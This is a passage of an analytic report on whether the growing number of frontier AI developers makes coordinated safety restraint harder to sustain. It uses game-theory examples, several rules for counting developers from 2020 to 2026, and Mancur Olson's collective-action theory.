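# The number of frontier AI developers and whether they can coordinate on safety

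## What frontier developers would have to agree on, and why their number might matter

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models that match or nearly match the most capable ones available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Around 2020, only a handful of companies fit this definition. By 2025, many American, Chinese and European companies did, though the exact number depends on how they are counted.

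A developer practises self-restraint when it gives up some speed, money or capability to lower the risk its models pose to others. Developers coordinate when each makes its restraint depend on the others' restraint, by agreement or by mutual expectation. One might expect both to become rarer as the number of developers grows, because a firm with more rivals has more reason to doubt that holding back will achieve anything.

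In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing the whole field. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace on a single Saturday in September. They had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

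### Three grades of cooperation

Some forms of cooperation on safety require developers to give up much more than others. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several, from joint testing and the disclosure of near misses to an agreement to stop development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Sorting them into three grades by how much developers must give up helps show how the number of developers might matter.

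Sharing information about threats requires the least sacrifice. One company tells the others about a new way to misuse a model, an accident it narrowly avoided or a test that revealed a problem. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have a voluntary arrangement of this kind through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, although Felstead found few public details of how it works. The company sharing the information uses some staff time and may be embarrassed, but it keeps its model and its release date. If one firm stays silent, the others miss only what that firm knew. An extra member may even help by adding a source of warnings, though it could also leak secrets.

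Common minimum standards cost more, and the cost recurs with every model. They might cover tests before release, protection against theft, or access for outside inspectors. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) says the costs of careful development include spending on testing and research, the possible loss of a first-mover advantage, and lost revenue from products that a company declines to build. If a careless model harms only its maker's customers, a standard is worth having even when some firms ignore it. But if an accident at any firm would hurt everyone, everyone's safety depends on the least careful firm, and each new developer could be less careful than the existing ones.

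Slowing or pausing development is the most demanding level of coordination because a firm gives up its place in the race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, distinguishes pacing from a halt. Under pacing, training continues, but companies take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Amodei also argues that companies in democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects before those projects pull ahead. One capable developer outside the agreement can therefore cancel the benefit of a pause. The number of developers is a poor guide to this risk, since twenty firms that trail by two years threaten a pause less than one firm that trails by a month.

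The legal risk also depends on the type of agreement. Felstead examines the danger that American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, might prohibit safety cooperation. Exchanging information can reveal commercially sensitive plans, while an agreement to pause can look like an agreement to restrict output. This difference probably explains much of an apparent disagreement between two chief executives. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination on pace would need government support. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that OpenAI could address safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). According to Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026), an OpenAI executive disclosed that the three companies had already been working together on safety for several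 weeks.

### Why restraint can fail with only two firms

Analysts usually study the more demanding grades of agreement using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the popular version, given in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, everyone may be safer if all developers slow down together, but any developer that slows down alone risks defeat.

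A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own choice. A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, yet if all defect, each ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

Suppose each firm must decide once, without seeing the others' decisions, whether to cut a safety test. A firm that cuts the test gains 3 in saved time and money, but creates a risk that lowers every firm's payoff by 2, including its own. With two firms, if both keep the test, each ends at 0. If only one cuts it, that firm gets 3 − 2 = 1 and its rival gets −2. If both cut it, each gains 3 from its own decision and loses 2 from each firm's decision, ending at −1.

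If a firm expects its rival to keep the test, it gets 1 by cutting the test and 0 by keeping it, so it cuts. If it expects its rival to cut, it gets −1 by cutting and −2 by keeping, so it still cuts. Both firms therefore cut, which is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would have preferred that neither did.

Adding firms does not change this comparison. If *k* rivals cut the test, a firm gets −2*k* by keeping it and 1 − 2*k* by cutting it, so cutting gains it 1 for any *k* and any number of firms. The harm when all *n* firms cut the test does grow with *n*, because each firm then gets 3 − 2*n*.

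| Number of firms | One firm's net gain from cutting | Each firm's result if all keep the test | Each firm's result if all cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −7 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | −17 |

In a one-shot dilemma, restraint already fails with two firms, so adding eight more does not make it any less likely. But with ten firms, each loses 17 from the failure instead of 1. An enforceable agreement would therefore be worth far more to ten firms than to two.

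Trust would not be enough to make the firms cooperate either. In the general two-player test given by Askell and colleagues, a player should cooperate if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Here *p* is the chance that the other player cooperates, *a* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *b* from cooperating alone, *c* from defecting alone and *d* from mutual defection. With the figures above, the expected payoff is 2*p* − 2 from cooperating and 2*p* − 1 from defecting, so cooperating yields 1 less even when the firm is certain that its rival will cooperate (*p* = 1).

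### How the number could still matter

If the number of firms affects what they do, it must do so by changing something the example holds fixed, possibly the share of the harm that falls on the firm causing it. Suppose skipping a test causes 8 in total damage, divided evenly across the industry. With two firms, a firm that skips the test bears 4, more than the 3 it would gain, so both keep the test. With three, it bears only about 2.7 and gains by skipping the test, so adding a third firm ends restraint. But this result holds only if the harm is divided among the firms, like a fine or a clean-up bill. A catastrophe that closed every AI company would destroy each firm's whole business whether there were two firms or ten.

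The number of firms might also matter because it affects the chance that somebody defects. Suppose firms would rather keep the test so long as everyone else does. Each gets 2 if all keep it, and a firm that keeps it while any rival cuts it gets −2. A firm that cuts it gets 1 if all the others keep it and −1 if they do not. This game is a stag hunt, and it has two equilibria, one in which every firm keeps the test and one in which every firm cuts it. Which one the firms reach depends on how much they trust each other. With a single rival, a firm should keep the test if it thinks the rival more likely than not to do the same. With nine rivals, it needs better than even odds that all nine will keep it. If they decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be more than about 93 per cent likely to keep it.

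Real firms also deal with each other repeatedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes how Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The two often cooperated. Askell and colleagues warn that one-shot games make the prospects for cooperation look too bleak, because players who will meet again have reason to build trust and to fear retaliation. But developers can retaliate only if they detect a breach, and a larger field means more laboratories to watch.

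These other conditions can determine whether restraint lasts even when the number of developers is fixed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm advances beyond that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. All-out racing is an equilibrium unless this risk is high, and lasting joint restraint is an equilibrium unless it is low, so at intermediate risk both are equilibria. In one intermediate case, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows and 0.3448 if it races at once, so it races. Slowing would have earned it more if the rival had been playing the restrained strategy. Over much of the intermediate range, restraint is an equilibrium only if firms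 cannot conceal their internal advances for too long.

### The argument, premise by premise

The worry about numbers can now take the form of an argument.

1. The number of frontier developers has risen.
2. Restraint is costly to the firm that practises it, while its benefits go to everyone.
3. Restraint of that kind is harder to sustain as the number of firms rises.
4. Nothing outside the firms, such as law, liability or pressure from customers, makes up for the added difficulty.
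5. Therefore self-restraint among frontier developers collapses.

The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone, which show at most that restraint is harder than it was. To conclude that restraint collapses, one also needs a tipping point, meaning a number of firms beyond which it collapses, and a reason to think the field has passed it. The divided-harm example has a tipping point at three firms. In the stag hunt, the required trust rises gradually, and nobody can name the critical number without knowing how much the firms trust one another.

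"Collapse" can also mean several things. A joint agreement may dissolve or never form, while individual companies keep their own safeguards. Safeguards may fall to the minimum that law and customers enforce. At the extreme, Askell and colleagues describe a race in which firms cut safety until even winning is barely worthwhile. They also point out that cooperation comes in degrees, so a firm may drop one precaution and keep five. The strong claim that most developers give up costly safeguards they would otherwise have kept needs much more evidence than the lapse of a pact.

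Testing premise 1 means counting the firms close enough to the front to affect the leaders' choices, as well as the leaders themselves. The useful evidence for premise 2 is how much restraint has delayed releases, reduced sales and let rivals gain ground. These losses may be smaller than they look. Askell and colleagues concede that coming first is not always an advantage, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract recruits and rivals then copy them. This is a chief executive's account of the company's own strategy, and Amodei grants that the effect is stronger for the leading firm. To the extent that the effect operates, though, it offsets some of the losses from restraint.

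Premise 3 is the hardest to test. A fair comparison would track one grade of cooperation as the number of firms grew, while the closeness of the race and the size of the danger stayed roughly constant. Askell and colleagues expect close frontrunners to make cooperation harder, so two evenly matched companies might cooperate less than one clear leader and ten firms trailing it. Closeness is especially hard to hold constant because an entrant that catches up both adds to the number of frontier developers and tightens the race.

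Evidence from other industries is relevant to premise 4. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make them pay for more of the harm they cause. Self-regulation has a mixed record. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's programme, perhaps because a government regulator backs it with real sanctions. In AI, a 2023 US order required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that the requirement disappeared after a change of administration. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the danger on "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" racing for market share and investors'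 cash. On that view, the danger comes from the lack of rules, and even a handful of firms is enough to create it.

Evidence for the conclusion itself has to come from which safeguards companies dropped, when they dropped them, and whether a rival's behaviour was the reason. Timing alone proves little, because models became more capable and more dangerous to mishandle over the same years in which the field grew. Declarations don't settle the question either. After the September endorsements, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. By then Anthropic had committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. These commitments are a form of restraint in a crowded field, but they belong to the middle grade and demand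 much less of a company than falling behind would.

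## How many frontier developers there were from 2020 to 2026

The first premise of that argument, that the number of frontier developers has risen, depends on how "frontier developer" is defined. Three firms had announced a model that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train by the end of 2023, and twelve had by mid-2025. But in October 2026, only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, held the top five places in a widely used capability ranking.

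### Four counting rules

The compute rule counts every firm that has trained a single model with more than a set amount of computation, or compute. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose systemic risks, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a projection by the research group Epoch AI. A fixed threshold is easy to write into law, but because budgets grow and chips improve, a firm can cross it years after the leaders did and still be counted.

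The lag rule counts firms whose best model trails the best available one by less than some cut-off, such as three or six months. If a follower's best model scores 100 on a test today, and the first public model to score 100 came out ninety days ago, the follower's capability lag is ninety days. Of the four rules, this one best captures the danger that an outsider poses to a pause. But it requires a test that all the firms' models have taken, and it measures how long a firm took to match an old model. Matching the current one may take more or less time.

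The independence rule counts firms that train their own models from scratch and leaves out those that adapt someone else's. Adapting is cheap because several developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In February 2025, for example, the search company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. An agreement about the pace of development wouldn't need to cover Perplexity's version, since Perplexity would have nothing newer to adapt if the firms that train such models stopped publishing new ones. But the version would have to be covered by an agreement on minimum safeguards, because a firm that can retrain a model can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

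Distillation falls between training a model and adapting one. A firm that distils a model trains its own on the answers of a stronger one, so it pays for a training run but relies partly on the work of the stronger model's developer. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, points to defences against distillation that Anthropic published in October 2026 and OpenAI in November. To the extent that followers depend on distillation, a pause by the leaders would slow them too, and a short lag behind the leaders would make them look like more of a threat than they are.

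The control rule counts decision-makers. Two laboratories with one owner count as one, because the owner can order both to stop. Firms linked only by a minority stake count separately. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, but OpenAI and Anthropic still decide for themselves when to release a model.

### Entrants, exits and absorbed teams

In 2020 the leading developers of large general-purpose models were OpenAI, Google's own research group and DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owned the last two, so two organizations controlled the three laboratories. OpenAI's GPT-3, published that year, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists five models above 10²³ operations by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, plus 94 more that had probably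 passed that threshold. These figures overstate the growth in the number of competing developers, because one developer can release a dozen models.

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The next year, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. Firms began to enter much faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

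Meta published the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023 and of Llama 2 in July (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). The research firm SemiAnalysis describes the largest version of Llama 2 as the first open model to approach the frontier. Researchers left Meta and DeepMind to found Mistral in Paris, which had released an open-weight model by September. Elon Musk announced xAI that summer. In China, Baidu and Alibaba launched chatbots in the spring of 2023, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI started that year. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, had existed since 2019.

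Alphabet merged its two laboratories into Google DeepMind in April 2023, which reduced the number of laboratories by one without changing the number of decision-makers.

Inflection's exit changed both numbers. It had trained a model at about the 10²⁵ threshold, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff and paid to license its models. Inflection survived and turned to business customers. Amazon hired the founders of Adept in a similar deal in June, and Google hired back the founders of Character.AI in August. None of these was an ordinary acquisition, so a register of companies would still include all three as independent firms, but a count of teams training frontier models would not.

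A firm can also drop out by switching to adapting other developers' models. The Chinese start-up 01.AI had trained Yi-Lightning, which Epoch AI estimates took just under 10²⁵ operations to train. Early in 2025 its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, gave up training the largest models, and the company began selling services built on DeepSeek's models.

Chinese developers supplied most of the next wave. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. Alibaba's Qwen3 family followed in April 2025, MiniMax's M1 in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 in July. The timeline of important open-weight releases that Lambert presented at Harvard includes only Meta and Mistral in 2023, but OpenAI and five Chinese developers in 2025. The timeline is one lecturer's selection, but the change is too large to be explained by his choices. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, counted only four substantial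 providers of closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's own service, in 2025.

It can be difficult to date a developer's exit, as Amazon showed in 2026. It shut its laboratory for artificial general intelligence in July, and according to Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host, everyone assumed that its Nova models were finished. But on 1 December Amazon published Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model in some time. NVIDIA announced Nemotron 4 Super the same day, and Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had released Inkling 2 Small a few weeks earlier. Musk's xAI had by then merged into his rocket company SpaceX and become SpaceXAI, which changed the owner's other business interests but not the number of rivals.

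### What the compute count includes and misses

Epoch AI's latest published list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations runs to mid-2025 and contains 33 models. They come from twelve developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, NVIDIA, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33.

By release date, OpenAI was the first of the twelve to cross the threshold, with GPT-4 in March 2023. Inflection and Google followed before the end of the year. Eight more firms crossed it in 2024, and only Huawei did in the first half of 2025. Most of the growth in this count therefore happened in 2024, soon after investors had seen from ChatGPT what such models could earn.

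The total depends on the compute threshold. Raising it to 2 × 10²⁵ operations removes Aramco, Inflection, NVIDIA and Huawei and leaves eight firms. The number falls further if the threshold is set relative to the largest training run. In its 2025 projection, Epoch AI treats a model as near the frontier if it used more than a tenth of that run's compute. The largest run on the mid-2025 list, for xAI's Grok-3, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so a firm would need a model above 4.6 × 10²⁵. By Epoch's estimates, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had one, and Meta's only such model was still in training. Epoch AI names the same five as the frontier developers with the most resources.

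| Compute needed to count, mid-2025 | Developers |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 12 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ operations | 8 |
| A tenth of the largest training run | 5 |

Many of the compute figures behind these counts are inferred. Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch's researchers estimated compute from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models whose compute they knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They also believe that 22 models fall below 10²⁵ FLOP but could not rule out that some exceed it, so the number of developers could be somewhat higher than twelve.

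DeepSeek is missing from the list, which is a more serious problem for the compute rule than any estimating error. The company reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of a word, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. R1 is V3 with further training, and Epoch counts the two as a single run. Yet according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), R1 matched a score that the best closed model had reached only 130 days earlier. Alibaba and Moonshot are also missing. Aramco, by contrast, is on the list at 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, though few people would name it among the companies that would have to agree to a pause.

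There is no usable compute count for 2026. Epoch projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. Nobody outside the companies and a few regulators can check that projection. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training compute among the subjects developers disclose least about. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found that researchers lack even a crude estimate for almost every leading model of the past year, and that the estimates they do have can be off by a factor of up to 30. A treaty or law that used compute to decide who must take part would first have to make developers report it.

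### Who is near the front in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on tests of capability, and Google comes next. In October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combined nine tests into one index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57, and the two firms took the first five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also tied for first that month on Epoch's index, which merges a different and larger set of benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google was closer to the lead on that index than at any time since February. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

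Ranking models by users' preferences gives a different order. The website Arena shows people two anonymous answers and asks which is better. In its ranking for 16 to 22 November, which appears in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the first three places, Meta the fourth and Anthropic the next six. OpenAI had no model in the top ten. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd, but its score was close to the leader's. It had 1488 points to the leader's 1527, and on the standard formula for such ratings, a gap of 39 points means that users would prefer the leader about 56 per cent of the time. Arena is the weaker evidence of which developers could overtake others, because the ability to please users in conversation differs from the abilities that a pause would try to limit.

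Raschka measures in days how far other firms trail the leaders, using a second Artificial Analysis index whose scale stays constant over time. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

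| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

These lags show no steady trend, and some of the changes don't reflect any developer's progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew to 93 days over the next 29 days because no one released a stronger open model. The lags also depend on which starting date is used. Artificial Analysis had tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October, so Moonshot had the capability at least eight days before the public could download it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may also have reached a given score well before they released the model that achieved it. If so, their real lead is longer than the public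 one.

Epoch AI's averages are similar. It put the lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. The lag has not shrunk, as it should have if Chinese and other open developers were steadily catching up, and there is also no sign that the leaders are pulling away for good.

The gap between open and closed models also depends on which tests are used. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that on 1 September the four highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed, the next four were open, and the best open model was 3 points behind the leader. Eight weeks later Artificial Analysis replaced or revised several of the component tests, and the gap grew to 12 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro did badly on scientific research tasks and on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, where it scored 37 per cent against the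 leader's 68, but it had the highest score of any model measured on a test of practical command-line work.

Harmful capabilities matter more to a safety agreement than an overall average, and the followers seem to be further behind on them. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on cybersecurity tasks for Epoch in October 2026. The best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored where the leading closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this as a narrowing from the six to ten months it had found through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened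 again.

A model six months behind the frontier can still do damage. In a controlled test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

Under the lag rule, a limit of 100 days gives at least four frontier developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot. OpenAI and Google qualify because they scored above Moonshot in October. Amazon narrowly qualifies if the limit is 180 days. Both counts are minimums, because Raschka's calculation covers open-weight models and does not date the best closed models of Meta, SpaceXAI or Alibaba. There is no single right cut-off, because the longer a leading developer waits, the more firms could overtake it.

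### Weighing the firms instead of counting them

All four rules treat a firm as either in or out. Economists who study market concentration often avoid that choice by weighting each firm by its share of the market. The effective number of firms is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

If *n* firms have equal shares, *N* equals *n*. The more unequal the shares, the further *N* falls below the number of names.

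Suppose a hypothetical market has four developers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The squares of their shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so the effective number of developers is 1/0.30, or 3.3. If ten more firms enter with 1 per cent each, taking customers from the original four in proportion to their shares, the original four are left with 36, 27, 18 and 9 per cent. The squares of those shares add up to 0.243, and the ten entrants add 0.0001 each, or 0.001 together. The total is 0.244, so the effective number rises to 4.1.

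| Illustrative field | Names | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20 and 10% | 4 | 3.3 |
| 36, 27, 18 and 9%, plus ten firms at 1% | 14 | 4.1 |

The number of firms more than triples, but the effective number rises by less than one, entirely because the leaders lose a tenth of their business. If a thousand tiny firms shared that 10 per cent, the effective number would still be about 4.1.

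For real firms, it is hard to decide which quantity to use for the shares. Using revenue would make the field look very concentrated. In August 2026 OpenAI was earning over $40 billion a year, and Anthropic had reportedly reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*. Counting only these two, Anthropic has roughly 62 per cent of the revenue and OpenAI 38 per cent, which gives an effective number of 1.9. Including the other developers would raise it, but several of them are divisions of larger companies and do not report AI revenue separately.

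Technical leadership looks more dispersed. In Artificial Analysis's October index, Anthropic's models led four of the nine tests, OpenAI's led two, and Google's, Meta's and Moonshot's led one each, which gives an effective number of 3.5 developers. Weighting the twelve developers on Epoch's compute list by how many of the 33 models each had made gives 7.3. However, that figure includes Inflection, which had stopped competing, and counts a model from 2023 as much as one from 2025.

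The effective number, *N*, is useful for judging how many firms set the pace and prices that other firms must respond to. It is a bad guide to who could spoil an agreement, because a firm like Moonshot might earn 1 per cent of the industry's revenue and add almost nothing to *N* while trailing the best model by only three months. A low *N* therefore does not mean that the leaders could safely make an agreement without the other firms.

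### The counts by year

The table below compares the four rules. The compute column is a running total of firms that had announced a model above 10²⁵ operations, according to the estimates on Epoch's list. The control column starts with the two owners of the leading laboratories in 2020. From 2023 it matches the compute column, except that it excludes Inflection after Microsoft hired its team.

The 2025 figure for independent training is the eleven firms remaining on Epoch's list plus DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot. It is a minimum and includes companies such as Aramco that were never close to the lead. A dash means no reliable figure exists.

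| Year | Compute: firms above 10²⁵ operations | Lag: firms close to the best model | Lag of the best open-weight model | Independent training | Separate control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | — | — | — | 2 |
| 2021 | 0 | — | — | — | — |
| 2022 | 0 | — | — | — | — |
| 2023 | 3 | — | — | — | 3 |
| 2024 | 11 | — | 71 days (Llama 3.1, at release) | — | 10 |
| 2025 | 12 (mid-year) | — | 3 months (average, October) | at least 15 (mid-year) | 11 (mid-year) |
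| 2026 | — | at least 4 within 100 days; at least 5 within 180 days | 93 days (3 December); 6–7 months on cybersecurity (October) | — | — |

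## Why larger groups may fail to provide a shared good

Two owners controlled the leading laboratories in 2020, and by 2025 counts of developers ranged from five to at least fifteen. The best-known reason to expect such growth to weaken restraint comes from the American economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups serve their members' common interests worse than small ones do.

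### Olson's argument

Olson wrote about collective goods, which are benefits that nobody can feasibly withhold from any member of a group once one member has them. If an industry wins a tariff, every firm in it can charge more, including those that paid nothing towards the lobbying. Each firm wants the tariff but would like the others to pay for it. Free riding is enjoying such a benefit while leaving others to provide it. An AI developer free rides when it gains from its rivals' restraint without showing restraint itself.

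A member acting alone compares the whole cost of the good with its own share of the benefit. If the good is worth *B* to a group of *n* equal members and costs *c*, a member will pay for it only when *B*/*n* is greater than *c*.

Suppose a test for a dangerous capability costs 10 to develop and would prevent 60 in losses that the industry's firms would otherwise share equally.

| Number of firms | Each firm's share of the benefit | Net gain to a firm that pays alone |
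|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 20 |
| 5 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | −4 |
| 20 | 3 | −7 |

With ten firms, the test is still worth six times its cost. If all ten split the cost, each would pay 1 and receive 6. But a firm that let the other nine pay would receive 6 and pay nothing, so each firm has a reason not to pay.

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough to pay for the good alone. In the example, a group of up to five firms is privileged. A latent group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Olson thought such a group would get nothing unless somebody rewarded the members who contributed or punished those who did not. In an intermediate group, no member would pay alone, but each can see what the others do. Olson held that such a group might or might not provide the good.

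A field of four or even fifteen frontier developers is at most what Olson calls an intermediate group, because each firm follows the others' releases closely. His theory therefore does not imply that restraint must fail at this size. It does suggest that restraint becomes harder as the field grows, because more firms have to agree, bargaining takes more effort, and a few willing firms are less likely to gain enough to justify restraint without the others.

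The theory also implies that inequality between firms helps. If one of the ten firms would receive 40 per cent of the benefit, its share is 24, and it will pay for the test alone while the other nine benefit without paying. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. Since Anthropic and OpenAI earn far more from AI models than most of their rivals, they have reason to pay for some shared goods whatever the small firms do. For such goods, the effective number of firms matters more than the total number.

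### When the benefit does not shrink

Olson's result depends on dividing the benefit by *n*, which is not appropriate for every good. The political scientist John Chamberlin challenged Olson on this point in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* (1974). If one member's enjoyment of a good takes nothing away from another's, adding members does not shrink each member's benefit. Esteban and Ray (2001) likewise trace Olson's result to goods that members must split.

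Suppose the test saves each firm 12, however many firms there are. A firm that pays 10 for it then gains 2, whether the industry has two firms or twenty. Olson noted in a footnote that a large group could get a little of a cheap good in this way, but he thought the case too rare to matter. If the test saves each firm only 8, no firm will pay for it alone, whatever the size of the industry. The same was true in the dilemma at the start of this report, where a firm always gained 1 by cutting a test.

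The number of firms can still matter when each firm gets the full benefit, because each may wait for another to pay. Suppose the test is again worth 12 to each firm, and that the firms cannot settle who should pay, so each decides at random with the same probability. In equilibrium, a firm must do equally well by paying and by waiting. Paying gives it 2, so waiting must also give it 2 on average. This happens when the chance that all the others wait is 10/12. The chance that nobody pays is then about 69 per cent with two firms and about 82 per cent with ten. An agreement on whose turn it is to pay would solve this problem, and every firm would have a reason to keep it, since a firm still gains 2 when it pays.

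Averting an AI catastrophe resembles Chamberlin's case, since each firm would otherwise lose its whole business however many rivals it had. But one firm's care may still achieve less in a larger field. Suppose the danger comes from whichever firm first builds a certain kind of system, each firm is equally likely to be first, and careful work by that firm would lower the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. One firm's care then lowers the overall risk by 5 points if there are two firms and by 1 point if there are ten, so the benefit of that care shrinks as Olson's formula implies. If each firm instead runs a separate risk of causing an accident, one firm's care removes about the same amount of risk regardless of the number of firms.

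A shared market fits Olson's case better, since customers who go to one developer mostly do not go to another. A shared reputation fits it only partly, because any number of firms can benefit from public trust in AI, but they have to divide the revenue it brings. If a scandal would cost the industry a tenth of its sales, a firm with 1 per cent of those sales has little reason to spend much on preventing it.

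Olson drew a related distinction between inclusive and exclusive goods. A tax cut is an inclusive good for the firms lobbying for it, who welcome new members because they share the cost without reducing anyone's benefit. Higher prices are an exclusive good for firms that restrict output to get them. These firms want as few rivals as possible, but they need every remaining rival to take part, because one that keeps producing can take the customers the others give up. Sharing warnings about threats is like lobbying, while a pause is like restricting output, since a developer that keeps training can take both the customers and the technical lead that the others give up. Each potential holdout therefore has bargaining power, and a larger group contains more potential holdouts.

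### Experiments with groups of four to a hundred

Economists can test the effect of group size by having people play games for small rewards. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) and *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) used the same basic game. In the 1994 version, each player received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds and divided them between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account earned its owner 1 cent, while one in the group account earned every member, including the giver, a fixed fraction of a cent.

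That fraction is the return. At a return of 0.30, a player who gives a token loses 0.7 cents overall. The gift is worth 1.2 cents in total to a group of four and 30 cents to a group of a hundred. A player who cares only about money gives nothing in either group, although everyone would earn more if they all gave all their tokens. The experimenters could hold the return constant as the group grew, as in Chamberlin's case, or let it fall, as in Olson's.

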